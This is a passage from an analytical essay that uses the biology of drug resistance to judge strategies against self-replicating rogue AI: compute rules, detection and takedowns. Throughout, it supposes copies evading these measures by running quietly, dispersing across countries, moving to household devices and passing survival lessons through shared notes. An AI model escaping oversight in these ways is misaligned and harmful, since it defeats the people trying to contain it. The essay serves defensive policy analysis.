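Defenders of high doses aim for a specific level, the mutant prevention concentration, which is the lowest dose at which no microbe with a single resistance mutation can multiply. Above it, a microbe needs two mutations at once. Sudden pressure nearly always won in the invented example of 10,000 copies for the same reason. Day and Read accept that this works if full resistance always passes through an intermediate stage and the dose kills every microbe at that stage. Often one of these conditions fails, because patients miss doses, the drug reaches some tissues poorly, or bacteria acquire a complete resistance gene from a neighbour. Once any resistant microbes appear, competitive release matters again. Removing the intermediate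 stage makes full resistance rarer, but it also gives a greater advantage to any microbe that becomes fully resistant.

### Malaria in mice

Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, tested competitive release in mice infected with *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite. Each mouse carried a mixture in which resistant parasites were extremely rare. One experiment started with about ten resistant parasites to a million susceptible ones. In the other, the researchers added about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible population was near its peak, so the ratio was closer to ten in a billion. They began treatment with the drug pyrimethamine on the sixth day. Light treatment was one day at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, moderate treatment was one day at 8, and aggressive treatment was five or seven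 days at 8.

In untreated mice, the resistant parasites hardly ever became numerous enough to detect. Mice that received more of the drug ended up with more resistant parasites. The researchers used the numbers of transmissible parasites to estimate the chance that a mosquito would pick up resistant malaria. That chance was negligible after light treatment and rose 162-fold after aggressive treatment. Untreated mice were the sickest, but aggressively treated mice were no healthier than lightly treated ones. In the first experiment, the aggressively treated mice lost more weight early on and had a second bout of anaemia later, when the resistant parasites took over.

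The experiment is strong evidence for competitive release but weaker evidence about which strategy is best overall. The researchers introduced the resistant parasites themselves, so aggressive treatment could not prevent them from arising, which is its main purpose. The moderate and aggressive groups also received the same daily dose for different lengths of time. Because resistance rose with every increase in treatment, the results show the hazard curve rising but not reaching a peak.

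Pollitt, Huijben and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential*, examined both sides of the dilemma with one drug, artesunate. Among parasites never before exposed to the drug, none survived in the 15 mice that received 16 milligrams per kilogram or more, but two of the five mice given 8 milligrams had enough surviving parasites to start new infections. The researchers passed these survivors from mouse to mouse while raising the dose in steps. After 23 passages the parasites could survive 64 milligrams, the most a mouse can take without toxic effects and four times a dose that had cleared every infection with the original parasites.

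They then mixed parasites from one of these partly selected lines with susceptible ones. Under strong treatment, resistant parasites came to dominate the transmissible stages, and the mice were no better off than under lighter treatment. So strong treatment with the same drug helped before resistance existed but backfired once it was present.

### How much competition there has to be

Colijn and Cohen (2015), in *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance*, investigated why some models favoured high doses and others low ones. They took a model that its creators had used to support aggressive treatment and ran it with 60,000 random combinations of growth rates, immune strength and other parameters. Some combinations favoured high doses and others low ones, and small changes in several parameters at once could reverse the result.

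The most important factor was effective competition, Colijn and Cohen's term for the net amount by which a decrease in one strain benefits the other. Ordinary bacteria compete with resistant ones but also mutate into them, so reducing the ordinary strain can either help or harm the resistant one. To measure the net effect, they cut the ordinary strain by 5% in an untreated infection and calculated what happened to the resistant strain immediately afterwards. This test predicted whether treatment would increase resistance with a score of 0.94, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

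Moderate treatment did better when the resistant strain grew fast, when the immune system was weak, and especially when resistant bacteria were present from the start. Aggressive treatment did better when resistant bacteria were poor competitors and depended on new mutations to keep up their numbers. Colijn and Cohen add that a treatment can prevent resistance in the patient and still promote it in the community, because people cured of the ordinary strain can then catch the resistant one.

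A later model makes the case for low doses look weaker. Czuppon, Day and colleagues (2023), in *A stochastic analysis of the interplay between antibiotic dose, mode of action*, derived the chance φ that a single resistant cell, surrounded by ordinary ones, founds a lineage that survives a long treatment. For a drug that kills cells, and competition that slows their division, it is:

φ = 1 / [1 + (d/ρ)(1 + k/s)]

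Here d is the resistant cell's death rate, ρ is its net growth rate without competitors, k is the drag that the ordinary cells exert on it at the start, and s is how much faster it would grow than they do under the drug. In their main example, a fully resistant cell has d = 0.5 and ρ = 1.75 per day, and k is 2. Ordinary cells grow at 2 per day without the drug, which is enough to exclude the resistant one. The formula then gives:

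| Effect of the drug on ordinary cells | s | Chance that a fully resistant cell's lineage survives |
|---|---|---|
| Halves their net growth | 0.75 | 49% |
| Just stops their growth | 1.75 | 62% |
| Makes them decline at 10 per day | 11.75 | 75% |
| Removes them instantly | no limit | 78% |

Most of the competitive release has already happened by the time the drug is strong enough to help. Going from a dose that barely works to the strongest imaginable raises the chance of resistance only from 62% to 78%, and for a partly resistant strain that chance eventually falls again as the dose rises. In the simulations, the worst dose was usually close to the one that just stops the ordinary strain from growing, which is at or just below the bottom of the feasible window. Czuppon and colleagues therefore conclude that hitting hard is best for drugs that block cell division and often best for drugs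 that kill. Day is an author of both papers, and the later one is consistent with the earlier one. The best dose is still at one end of the window, but it is at the upper end more often than the malaria experiments suggest.

### When treatment itself causes mutations

So far we have assumed that a stronger dose always means fewer new mutants. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*. Some antibiotics and cancer drugs damage DNA or put cells under stress, which can raise the mutation rate. In their model, increasing the dose past a certain point kills hardly any more cells but keeps raising the mutation rate.

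A declining population should produce N₀u/r new variants before it dies out. Suppose N₀ is a million, and weak, medium and strong measures shrink the population by 10%, 40% and 50% per generation. If u stays at one in a million, the expected numbers of new variants are 10, 2.5 and 2, so the strong measure is best. But if the medium and strong measures raise u to two and four in a million, the expected numbers are 10, 5 and 8, so the medium measure is best.

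Kuosmanen and colleagues simulated 2,000 treatments at each dose and found the same pattern. The chance of a cure was highest at a dose of about 105, well below the dose of about 1,000 at which the drug's effect levelled off. The strongest dose produced almost five times as many resistance mutations as the best dose, even though the drug raised the mutation rate less than tenfold.

Day and Read find an intermediate dose the worst choice, while Kuosmanen and colleagues find it the best. These results are compatible because the models leave out different things. Kuosmanen and colleagues start with no resistant cells, so S is zero, and assume that ordinary cells don't affect whether a resistant one survives, so there is no competitive release. Day and Read's main analysis assumes that higher doses produce fewer mutants, though they note that high doses would be riskier if the drug itself caused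 mutations. The word "intermediate" also refers to different doses in the two papers. The best dose for Kuosmanen and colleagues is well below the maximum but easily strong enough to wipe out the ordinary cells, whereas the hazard curve usually peaks where a drug barely stops them. One drug could show both effects, with a hazard that peaks at a low dose, dips, and rises again. The rule of choosing one end of the window would then fail, because it assumes a single peak.

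### Which end of the window for rogue AI

Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from oncology*, report that few experiments have yet compared strategies against resistance, and say it is an open question whether lessons from cancer hold for bacteria or crop pests. Software is even less like cancer, and no one has measured a hazard curve for any countermeasure against AI. The model is mainly useful for identifying what defenders would need to know.

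It fits best where a measure's strictness can be adjusted by degrees. Cloud companies, for instance, could suspend only the accounts that are almost certainly running a rogue AI, or any account that looks slightly odd. The feasible window would run from the most lenient rule that still shrinks the population to the strictest that honest customers would put up with.

Competitive release could occur only if susceptible copies take up resources that resistant copies would otherwise use. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) lists computing capacity, credentials and places to run as resources that could determine which variants reproduce. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a contained experiment in which twenty AI agents competed by answering arithmetic problems for money. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were a mutated version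 of those of one of the five most profitable agents. Every removal therefore made room for a relative of a successful agent, but only because the researchers had fixed the number of places.

Outside a laboratory, the number of places where copies could run may depend on the model's size. If Air and colleagues are right that vulnerable servers with big enough processors are hard to find, copies of a large model might compete fiercely for them. Copies of a model small enough to run on cheap household devices would at first have millions of unoccupied devices available.

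Copies might even help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members cooperate to break into new machines and never run short of computing power or credentials. In such a population, removing susceptible copies would weaken the resistant ones too, the reverse of competitive release. They acknowledge that scarcity would change how many new copies each copy adds.

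Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, give a formula that shows how much the amount of room matters. It sets the competition that susceptible individuals provide against the new resistant ones they produce. If resistance has no cost, the two balance when the number of resistant individuals is:

R = ε(1 − δP)/δ

ε is the fraction of susceptible offspring that turn out resistant, P is the total population that the defenders tolerate, and 1/δ is the population at which crowding stops all replication. Above R, leaving susceptible individuals alive slows the resistant ones down, and below R it speeds them up. As an invented example, let ε be 1 in 10,000 and P be 5,000 copies. If there is room for only 10,000 copies, R is 0.5, so a single resistant copy would be enough to make the susceptible ones useful to defenders. With room for a million, R is about 100.

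The kind of measure matters as well as its strength. In the model by Czuppon and colleagues, drugs that kill cause more competitive release than drugs that only block division, although *The many dimensions of combination therapy* finds that killing can have the advantage when resistant mutants already exist. Seizing or cleaning a machine resembles killing, and leaves the machine empty for another copy to take, as botnet takedowns also can. Patching is closer to blocking division because it keeps out every copy that needs the flaw, resistant or not, without emptying any machines.

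Defenders would also need to know whether any tolerable measure stops the most resistant copies. If one does, they should use it and need not consider weaker ones, just as doctors use drug combinations against HIV. Such a measure is hard to name for copies that carry public weights and run where nobody will cooperate. Disconnection or destruction would stop them, but other users of the network might not tolerate it. The measure would also have to reach every copy at full strength, a condition that dosing at the mutant prevention concentration often fails to meet.

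| Situation | End of the window it favours |
|---|---|
| A tolerable measure stops even the most resistant copies | Strong |
| No such measure, and copies hardly compete or help one another | Strong, because it reduces the supply of new variants and releases little or nothing |
| No such measure, copies compete strongly, and resistant ones already exist | Weak |
| No such measure, copies compete strongly, and no resistant ones exist yet | Either, depending on how often new ones arise |
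| Stronger measures themselves cause copies to change | Neither end for certain; stop where extra force removes few more copies |

Weak measures have a further disadvantage against rogue AI that they do not have in medicine. In Day and Read's example, a low dose only has to keep the infection in check until the immune system clears it. Computer networks have no comparable defence. Routine patching and the replacement of old machines would remove some copies, but there is little reason to expect them to remove them all. Choosing the weakest effective measure would therefore probably mean accepting that some copies will keep running, and competition among them could at most slow the spread of the resistant ones.

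## Compute limits, detection and takedowns taken step by step

Few defenders would settle for the weakest effective measure for good. They would start there and tighten, which is safe unless surviving the mild measure leaves copies better able to survive the harsher one. A change in the copies is a stepping stone if it meets three conditions:

1. Copies can reach it while the weak measure is in force, before that measure removes them all.
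2. It persists in their descendants, or in records that other copies read.
3. It raises the chance of surviving the stronger measure, either directly or by making a further adaptation likelier.

The second condition does not require changing the weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read notes left by earlier instances. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The notes helped them set up software, but notes could presumably also carry lessons about surviving a countermeasure.

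The third condition depends on how the two measures are related. In this invented example, 40% of populations survive measure A by adapting to it, then grow back to their original size. Of populations that had never faced A, 20% would survive the stronger measure B.

| Effect of adapting to A | Adapted populations that survive B | Populations that survive A, then B | Populations that survive B used from the start |
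|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-protection: it helps against B | 60% | 24% | 20% |
| Independence: it makes no difference to B | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Trade-off: it makes B more dangerous | 5% | 2% | 20% |

Starting with A backfires only under cross-protection, and then only barely. Because A alone wipes out 60% of populations, starting with it is a mistake only if adapting to A raises survival under B from 20% to more than 50% (0.2/0.4). If 90% of populations survived A, that threshold would fall to 22%. The riskiest first step is therefore a measure that changes the population but rarely destroys it. The table also makes the gradual plan look slightly better than it should, because using A and B together on the first day would probably leave fewer than 20% of populations alive.

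Nobody has measured such rates for any pair of countermeasures against AI. For compute limits, detection and takedowns, we can only infer the test's result, mainly from how these measures work and partly from a few experiments on related problems.

### Limits on computing power

Limits on computing power might begin with closing suspicious accounts, move to identity checks for everyone who rents powerful processors, and end with controls built into the chips. Closing accounts is weak on its own, because a copy that lost one account could probably open another. Leading models were already good at obtaining computing power in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Lack of money might not stop a rogue AI either. METR (2024) had expected rogue agents to struggle to earn enough for hardware, or to obtain it without legal standing, but concluded that neither was a decisive barrier. It estimated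 that 5% of the business email fraud market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, imagines an AI that pays for its own cloud service, so that nobody has a reason to unplug it.

Spare accounts are still a poor stepping stone. Copies could easily acquire them and list them in shared notes, but an identity check that covered existing customers would threaten every account. Those opened under the same false identity might all be closed at once.

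Copies would be far better protected if they moved to hijacked household devices, using a model small enough to run on them. Such devices have no cloud account to close and no customer to verify, and controls on data-centre chips do not apply to them. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that a population would lose most of its speed and capability by moving. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host the smartest current models.

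For now, a population running a very large model would probably fail the first condition. It could not move from data centres to televisions and still work, so gradually tightening restrictions could remove it without meeting resistance. A model that needs only one data-centre processor, like those in the Palisade tests, is closer to being able to make that move. If small models improve as Anthropic forecasts, account closures that are harmless today could start to favour copies that need no account.

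### What the compute rules cover

American rules on access to computing power are mostly export controls, meant to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. A broader duty has stalled. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025. (KYC stands for "know your customer", a term borrowed from banking.)

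The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review of applications to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. Applicants must describe how the buyer will check its own customers and list any remote users based in, or with owners in, China, Russia or six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs permission to give undisclosed users model weights trained on them.

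The second rule, issued in November, covers chips in data centres anywhere in the world. It requires a licence if a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An earlier notice, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in May, also let genuine data-centre operators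 keep using the chips they had.

The legal authority for the November rule may be uncertain. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate has its own version (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

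Hardware controls are further off. A House committee has approved a bill that would require location tracking for exported chips, and the Senate's defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Tracking would help find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal a rogue AI running on a chip that had not been moved.

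A rogue AI could evade all of these rules, which depend on where a customer comes from and how much computing power it uses. A copy with a stolen American identity would look like a domestic customer, and a copy that needs only one processor would use less than a seven-hundredth of the November threshold.

Proposals for closer monitoring would help only partly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies report each customer's total computation twice a year, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the seconds of use. A rogue AI population that doubled every two weeks would grow about 8,000-fold between reports. The companies would also need to share information, because customers can split their work between providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that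 identity checks have the same weakness, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another provider or another country.

More frequent reports might not reveal much either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that a cloud provider would notice even heavy use of AI to search code for flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspections meant for large clusters also become less effective when AI work is spread over many small ones.

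Stricter checks burden honest customers too. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects that regulators could hardly separate risky cyber work from routine work, and that broad checks might drive people out of security research. It recommends first trying heavier penalties, better enforcement and better security practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that partly answers the privacy objection. Providers would count processor-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without looking at customers' data or code. This would still leave small users alone, including any rogue copy that uses little compute.

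### Detection that grows more sensitive

Detection is the countermeasure most like a rising dose of a single drug, and it probably meets all three conditions for stepping-stone adaptation. Suppose defenders at first flag only machines that send enormous files or scan the network constantly, and then lower the threshold every month. Copies that happen to work slowly escape the first threshold, and their descendants can inherit the slower pace through their instructions. The slower pace also helps against the next threshold, because the defenders are still watching the same signal.

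But hiding can require much more computation, at least in the related problem of concealing AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity use of data centres and looked for the regular rhythm of training. Their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises they tested worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result.

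A disadvantage like that could decide whether quiet copies spread. In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, copies work independently, and the population grows only if κq > μ, where q is the chance that a copy's attempt to add others succeeds, κ is the average number of copies a successful attempt adds, and μ is the fraction of copies lost during the time an attempt takes.

In an invented example, each copy adds an average of 0.3 copies a week (κq) and 10% of copies disappear each week (μ), so the population doubles in just under four weeks. Defenders then make detection sensitive enough to remove 35% of ordinary copies a week, so their number falls. Quiet copies still disappear at only 10% a week, but if hiding slows their replication as much as it did in the training simulations, each adds only 0.08 to 0.16 copies a week. They die out with no further action at the low end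 of that range, but at the high end they grow by about 5.5% a week and take three months to double. Even then, defenders who tighten detection every month would face only about a quarter more of them each time. Gradual detection can therefore succeed even when a stepping stone exists, provided that using it slows growth enough.

Slowness can protect a copy from a quick check, but a slow copy also needs more time on each machine, which gives defenders longer to notice it. The day-long result suggests that defenders might do better by combining evidence over a longer period than by repeatedly lowering the threshold for a single observation.

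Power monitoring may be of little use against rogue copies, because they would mostly run finished models rather than train new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a processor and built a detector using only examples of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But the permitted work included running models, so the detector would presumably not have flagged a rogue copy.

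In continuous use, the same detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A rate based on one alarm is uncertain, but at that rate ten thousand sensors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Defenders can make detection more sensitive only while they can still check the alarms, and copies too quiet to be detected at that limit could persist indefinitely.

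### Takedowns one host at a time

Defenders who clear hosts one by one can win without a single decisive strike if they work faster than the copies spread. A thousand copies that double every two weeks add about 50 a day at first. If defenders clear 60 a day, the last copy is gone in about five weeks. If they clear only 40, there are nearly 1,900 copies by then. Both calculations leave out adaptation and assume that defenders can find and reach every host.

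Takedowns are harder when copies are dispersed. Anthropic warns that replicating models would have no central switch-off point, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Thickstun gave Gulf News the example of copies that reappear in Russia after defenders shut them down elsewhere, though he thinks current models are too large for this to be realistic.

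A copy's descendants inherit its instructions but not necessarily its location. A copy on a server in an uncooperative country may survive by luck, and any descendants that spread back into networks where the police can act are as easy to remove as other copies. Dispersal meets the second condition only if the descendants stay out of reach or inherit instructions that lead them to scatter again. It meets the third only if the later, stronger takedown has some of the same gaps as the first. A coordinated action that included the uncooperative country would remove the protection.

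Dispersal also makes it harder for copies to coordinate, because they have to communicate over slower connections and defenders may notice the traffic. If a population can grow only when its copies cooperate, splitting it into isolated groups could make it shrink, even though each copy is harder to reach.

### Choosing what comes next

Anthropic's researchers think rogue replication could take several forms, as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. One is a slow "digital slime mold" spread over insecure devices, another a powerful model that breaks into data centres at a high pace, and another a model that scams people for compute credits. Identity checks would mainly hurt the scammer, and might leave the field to the slime mould. The likely effects of each partial adaptation on later measures, all of them inferred, are:

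| Partial adaptation | Against stricter compute checks | Against more sensitive detection | Against a broader takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model on scattered devices | Strong protection | Harmful if the devices must exchange a lot of data | Some protection, because there are more hosts to clear |
| Quieter, slower operation | Little effect | Protection, unless defenders combine evidence over time | Helps copies escape notice, but slows recovery |
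| Dispersal across countries | Protection where rules differ | Protection where nobody is looking | Protection only where the takedown has gaps |

Defenders who have driven copies off rented servers would therefore gain little from tightening the rules on renting. They would do better to have internet providers look for infected household devices and restrict their connections while the copies there are still slow.

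## Adaptation by selection and adaptation by learning

In the earlier examples, slower operation and spare accounts spread because the copies that happened to have them outlasted the rest. An AI model can also notice that its logins keep failing, figure out why, and do something else. This is learned adaptation, in which a copy changes its behaviour because of information it has gained. Microbes can do very little of it. It matters for the choice between gradual and sudden pressure because a copy that can work out a complete defence does not need the intermediate stages that sudden pressure removes.

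### Four routes of change

In adaptation by selection, copies whose instructions help against a countermeasure leave more descendants, so the population changes even if no single copy does. In adaptation by learning, a single copy changes, and the lesson lasts as long as its working memory. The lesson becomes heritable if the copy writes it into notes or instructions that its descendants receive. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals passed on traits they acquired in life. Copies running at the same time can also exchange lessons directly, much as bacteria pass resistance genes to their neighbours.

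| Route | Speed | Where the change is kept | Dependence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal survival of inherited variants | Many generations if the variant starts out rare | Weights, code, instructions or notes of the surviving lineages | Complete, unless variants differ in how fast they replicate |
| Learning within one copy | Within the copy's lifetime | That copy's memory, which disappears when it stops | None |
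| Inheritance of what a copy learned | One replication per step | Notes, instructions or retrained weights | None, though only copies that survive long enough to replicate pass anything on |
| Sharing between living copies | As fast as copies can exchange messages | Every copy that receives the lesson, and any common store | None |

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that applies to the memory column. A change confined to one session vanishes when someone resets the agent. A persistent change can be in the model's weights, its stored text, the tools it has written for itself, or the way its parts fit together. Changes to text are easy to reverse, but nobody can precisely undo a change to the weights. The notes that helped later instances of a small model in Anthropic's test were persistent changes to stored text.

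*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of several routes to adaptation in a mathematical model. Individuals in a large population choose between two actions, and in each generation only those whose action suits the current conditions reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. The first action succeeds 40% of the time at the start, and this later changes permanently to 60%. At the time of the change, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already divides itself 60:40. Lo and Zhao counted the generations until the population had recovered 99% of the growth it was losing by behaving in the old way.

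With selection alone, this took about 145 generations. For most of that time little visibly changed, because the adapted lineage was growing from almost nothing. Each tenfold reduction in its initial share adds about 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so the population never adapts if nobody starts with the new behaviour. When individuals could also learn a tenth of the remaining difference in each generation and pass it on, the time fell to 22 generations, and the rarity of the adapted lineage hardly mattered. When they could also try out one random improvement per generation, it fell to 6.2 generations. With ten trial improvements instead of one, it fell only to 3.9.

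These figures measure speed, not survival, because the model includes no risk of extinction. The model also assumes that individuals learn in the right direction. Lo and Zhao examine the case where they don't, and there trying more improvements only brings individuals to the wrong behaviour sooner. A copy of a rogue AI that blamed its losses on the wrong cause could learn quickly without becoming any safer from countermeasures.

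Selection would eventually correct such a mistake, because it depends on which copies survive and not on what they believe about why, but it corrects small mistakes slowly. If learning in Lo and Zhao's example led to a 55:45 division instead of 60:40, a lineage that divided 60:40 would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation. By their formula, it would take roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population, compared with about 110 against a population that did not learn.

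### When selection can act on AI systems

Natural selection requires variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction that result from the inherited variation. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems would come to meet these conditions and evolve drives to preserve themselves and accumulate resources. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar argument in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They warn that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of such systems will select most strongly for traits that help them escape control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics and pests evolving resistance to pesticides.

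Selection in this sense acts on whole models and their lineages, as people or circumstances determine which are copied and which are abandoned. It does not include training, which *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as development, comparable to the growth of a single organism.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows in a contained experiment that selection can change a population of AI agents even when none of them learns. Its twenty agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid them. They all used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In a market that charged for every word fragment an agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents with terser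 instructions cost less and made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs of that second market, all the final agents descended from one founder.

In the second market, accuracy fell even though it had no price, because it was tied to length, which had one. Selection by a countermeasure could likewise alter traits that the countermeasure does not act on directly, in ways defenders might welcome or regret.

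Philosophers and biologists disagree about how close real AI systems are to evolving in the wild. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Developers choose which models to keep, as farmers choose which animals to breed, and this need not produce selfish or dangerous systems. Boudry and Simon Friederich earlier argued in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because tests of a complex system's behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

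Much of this dispute falls away for a rogue AI population, which by definition reproduces outside anyone's control. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. The three conditions still have to hold, however, and they might not:

- Exact copies with identical notes provide no variation.
- If copies keep rewriting their notes, descendants may soon have little in common with their ancestors, and heredity is weak.
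- If survival depends only on which countries' police cooperate, defenders remove copies without regard to their inherited traits.

A population could therefore replicate for a long time and barely evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators still need a reproducible way to determine when an AI deployment can evolve.

### What learning does to the case for sudden pressure

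Sudden pressure nearly always destroyed the hypothetical population of 10,000 copies, because full adaptation took two changes and copies could find them only by chance. Suppose instead that copies can work out that they need both changes, and that each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per generation of finding them together. Under full pressure, the number of original copies halves every generation, so they have about 20,000 chances in total to find both changes before they die out. On average, two copies become fully adapted. Each of these has a 0.2 chance of founding a lasting lineage, so the population survives with probability 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 0.33, compared with about 0.0002 without foresight.

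Gradual pressure still gives copies more time. Under half pressure the originals decline by only a tenth per generation, so 100,000 of them get a chance to find the changes. Ten should succeed, and the population survives with probability 1 − exp(−2), or 0.86, even without stepping stones. This assumes that copies can foresee the full pressure while still under half pressure, and that adapted copies do equally well under both.

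Sharing also removes the risk that an adaptation is lost because a single adapted copy would probably die out by bad luck. If a discovery reaches every running copy at once, the population survives as long as any copy makes that discovery before nearly all of them are gone.

| How copies find the two changes | Survival under sudden pressure | Survival under gradual pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, by chance | 0.02% | 42%, or about 80% counting changes made during regrowth |
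| Both together, by reasoning | 33% | At least 86% |
| Both together, and then shared with every copy | 86% | Nearly 100% |

Sudden pressure remains the better choice in every row, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of thousands to less than three, and then almost to nothing. When the advantage is that small, gradual action could be the better choice if overwhelming action has much greater downsides.

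A stronger blow restores little of the lost protection. Even if it is so severe that the original copies leave no successors, as long as each has one generation to find the two changes, one copy should succeed on average, and the population survives 18% of the time. Cutting the number of copies helps more. Against 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, the original full-pressure blow would leave a 4% chance of survival, or 18% if copies share what they find. Stopping copies within minutes of the first sign of trouble would also help, because they would have less time to find the changes.

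The calculation treats each copy's attempt as independent, which is doubtful for copies with identical weights. For example, there might be a one-in-ten chance that the model can find the two changes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise it cannot find them at all. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the population now survives sudden pressure only about 10% of the time, rather than 33%. If the model does have this ability, however, the population survives 98% of the time. The model's ability to adapt under pressure may then matter more than the timing of the defenders' measures, and defenders could investigate that ability beforehand in contained tests.

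### How flexibility affects inherited change

Biologists have long studied a milder version of the same problem in plasticity, an individual's ability to respond to its conditions without genetic change, as when skin tans in the sun. Plasticity can help a population adapt genetically by keeping it alive until useful mutations arise. It can also slow genetic change, because individuals with better genes have little advantage if everyone else can cope by adjusting.

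Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found both effects in one experiment with fruit flies, published in 2004. They bred populations to prefer laying eggs on one of two fruit-flavoured foods, and let some populations learn which food to avoid. Learning sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for one of the fruits and slowed it for the other. The direction of the effect therefore depended on what the flies had to adapt to, even within one species and one laboratory.

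Learned behaviour can also become inborn without offspring directly inheriting what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. If learning a skill takes a lot of time or resources, individuals born with part of it do better, and over generations selection can make more of it inborn. *Exploring Embodied Intelligence in Soft Robotics* reports a 2021 demonstration in which Fei-Fei Li's team let simulated creatures evolve new body shapes while each individual learned to move and carry out tasks.

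Lo and Zhao's model includes the hindering effect. As the maladapted lineage learns, the adapted one loses its advantage, and selection between them fades. A rogue AI population that coped with each measure by reasoning might therefore keep much the same inherited instructions throughout. Unless its copies wrote down their solutions, it would then need enough time and computing power to solve each problem anew, and defenders could exploit that need.

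Selection can also favour the ability to change. Some bacteria, known as mutators, mutate up to a thousand times faster than typical laboratory strains, but usually grow somewhat less well. *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* (Tuffaha and Wahl, 2025) models when such strains take over a population in a deteriorating environment. If the ordinary mutation rate is low, they are likely to take over only when conditions worsen very slowly, because a lineage must first become a mutator and then acquire the mutation that saves it. At intermediate mutation rates, mutators that arise during the change can spread almost equally well however fast conditions worsen. If the ordinary rate is low, mutators present from the start can also make the population considerably more likely to adapt in time to survive.

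The rogue AI counterpart of a mutator would be a lineage whose instructions lead it to experiment more. This could be the most general stepping stone, because a habit of experimenting might help against any countermeasure, while spare accounts help only against measures aimed at accounts. If the analogy holds, mild pressure over a long period would give such lineages time to spread. Experimenting would have drawbacks here too, since failed experiments break things and attract attention.

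### Telling the routes apart

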